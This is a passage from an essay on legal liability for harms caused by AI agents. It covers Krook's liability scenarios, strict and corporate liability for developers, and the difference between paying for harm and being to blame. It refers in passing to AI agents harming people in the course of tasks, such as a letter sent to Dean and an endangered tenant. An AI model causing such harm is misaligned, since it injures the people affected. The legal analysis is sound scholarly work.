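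Krook considers four possible culprits in each of five scenarios, and counts only one of the 20 as clearly liable and nine as not liable. These counts make the problem look bigger than it is, because five of the 20 are the AI agent itself, which can't be liable under current law, and others are people who may have done nothing wrong. Counting the scenarios in which nobody is liable would be more useful. In most of Krook's scenarios, whether anyone is liable depends on what the users and the people they hired knew.

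Legislators can fill much of this gap without deciding whether machines have minds, by creating offences that require only carelessness or no fault at all. Krook suggests strict liability for developers whose systems endanger society on a large scale, similar to the liability of firms whose chemicals get into rivers. Courts can also look for a state of mind in the company. Australian judges have found one in a company's systems and practices, even when no single employee knew all the facts. Krook argues that a developer that does hardly any safety testing could count as reckless under this approach.

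This is a sensible way to assign responsibility when many people contributed to a harm, but recklessness isn't the same as intention. A court shouldn't convict a firm that tested its agent too little as if it had planned a pyramid scheme. Krook rejects the alternative of punishing the agent. If a court banned one copy, the user could start another by opening a new chat window, and if it banned the whole model, it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

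### Paying for harm and being to blame

These cases show that courts can usually decide who must pay without settling what the machine understood, but they don't show that its understanding is irrelevant to responsibility. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, liability mainly serves to give injured people some recourse and everyone else a reason to take care. Neither purpose requires the person who pays to be the one most to blame.

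A developer may be strictly liable for a fault that it had every reason to think it had ruled out. Making it pay is still reasonable because it profits from the system and can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, which an injured tenant can't do. The law can also let blameworthy people off. A developer that never tests its system may owe no compensation if the system happens to harm nobody, though it was just as careless as one whose system sent the letter to Dean.

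Vicarious liability separates payment from blame even when the wrongdoer clearly understands. If a caseworker carelessly puts a tenant in danger, the housing association may have to compensate the tenant in full, even if it chose and trained the caseworker well. The caseworker is still to blame. If AI systems ever became moral agents, legislators could make firms pay for the systems' wrongs in the same way. The tenant would get the same compensation as if a faulty tool had harmed her, so the payment wouldn't show whether the system had wronged her.
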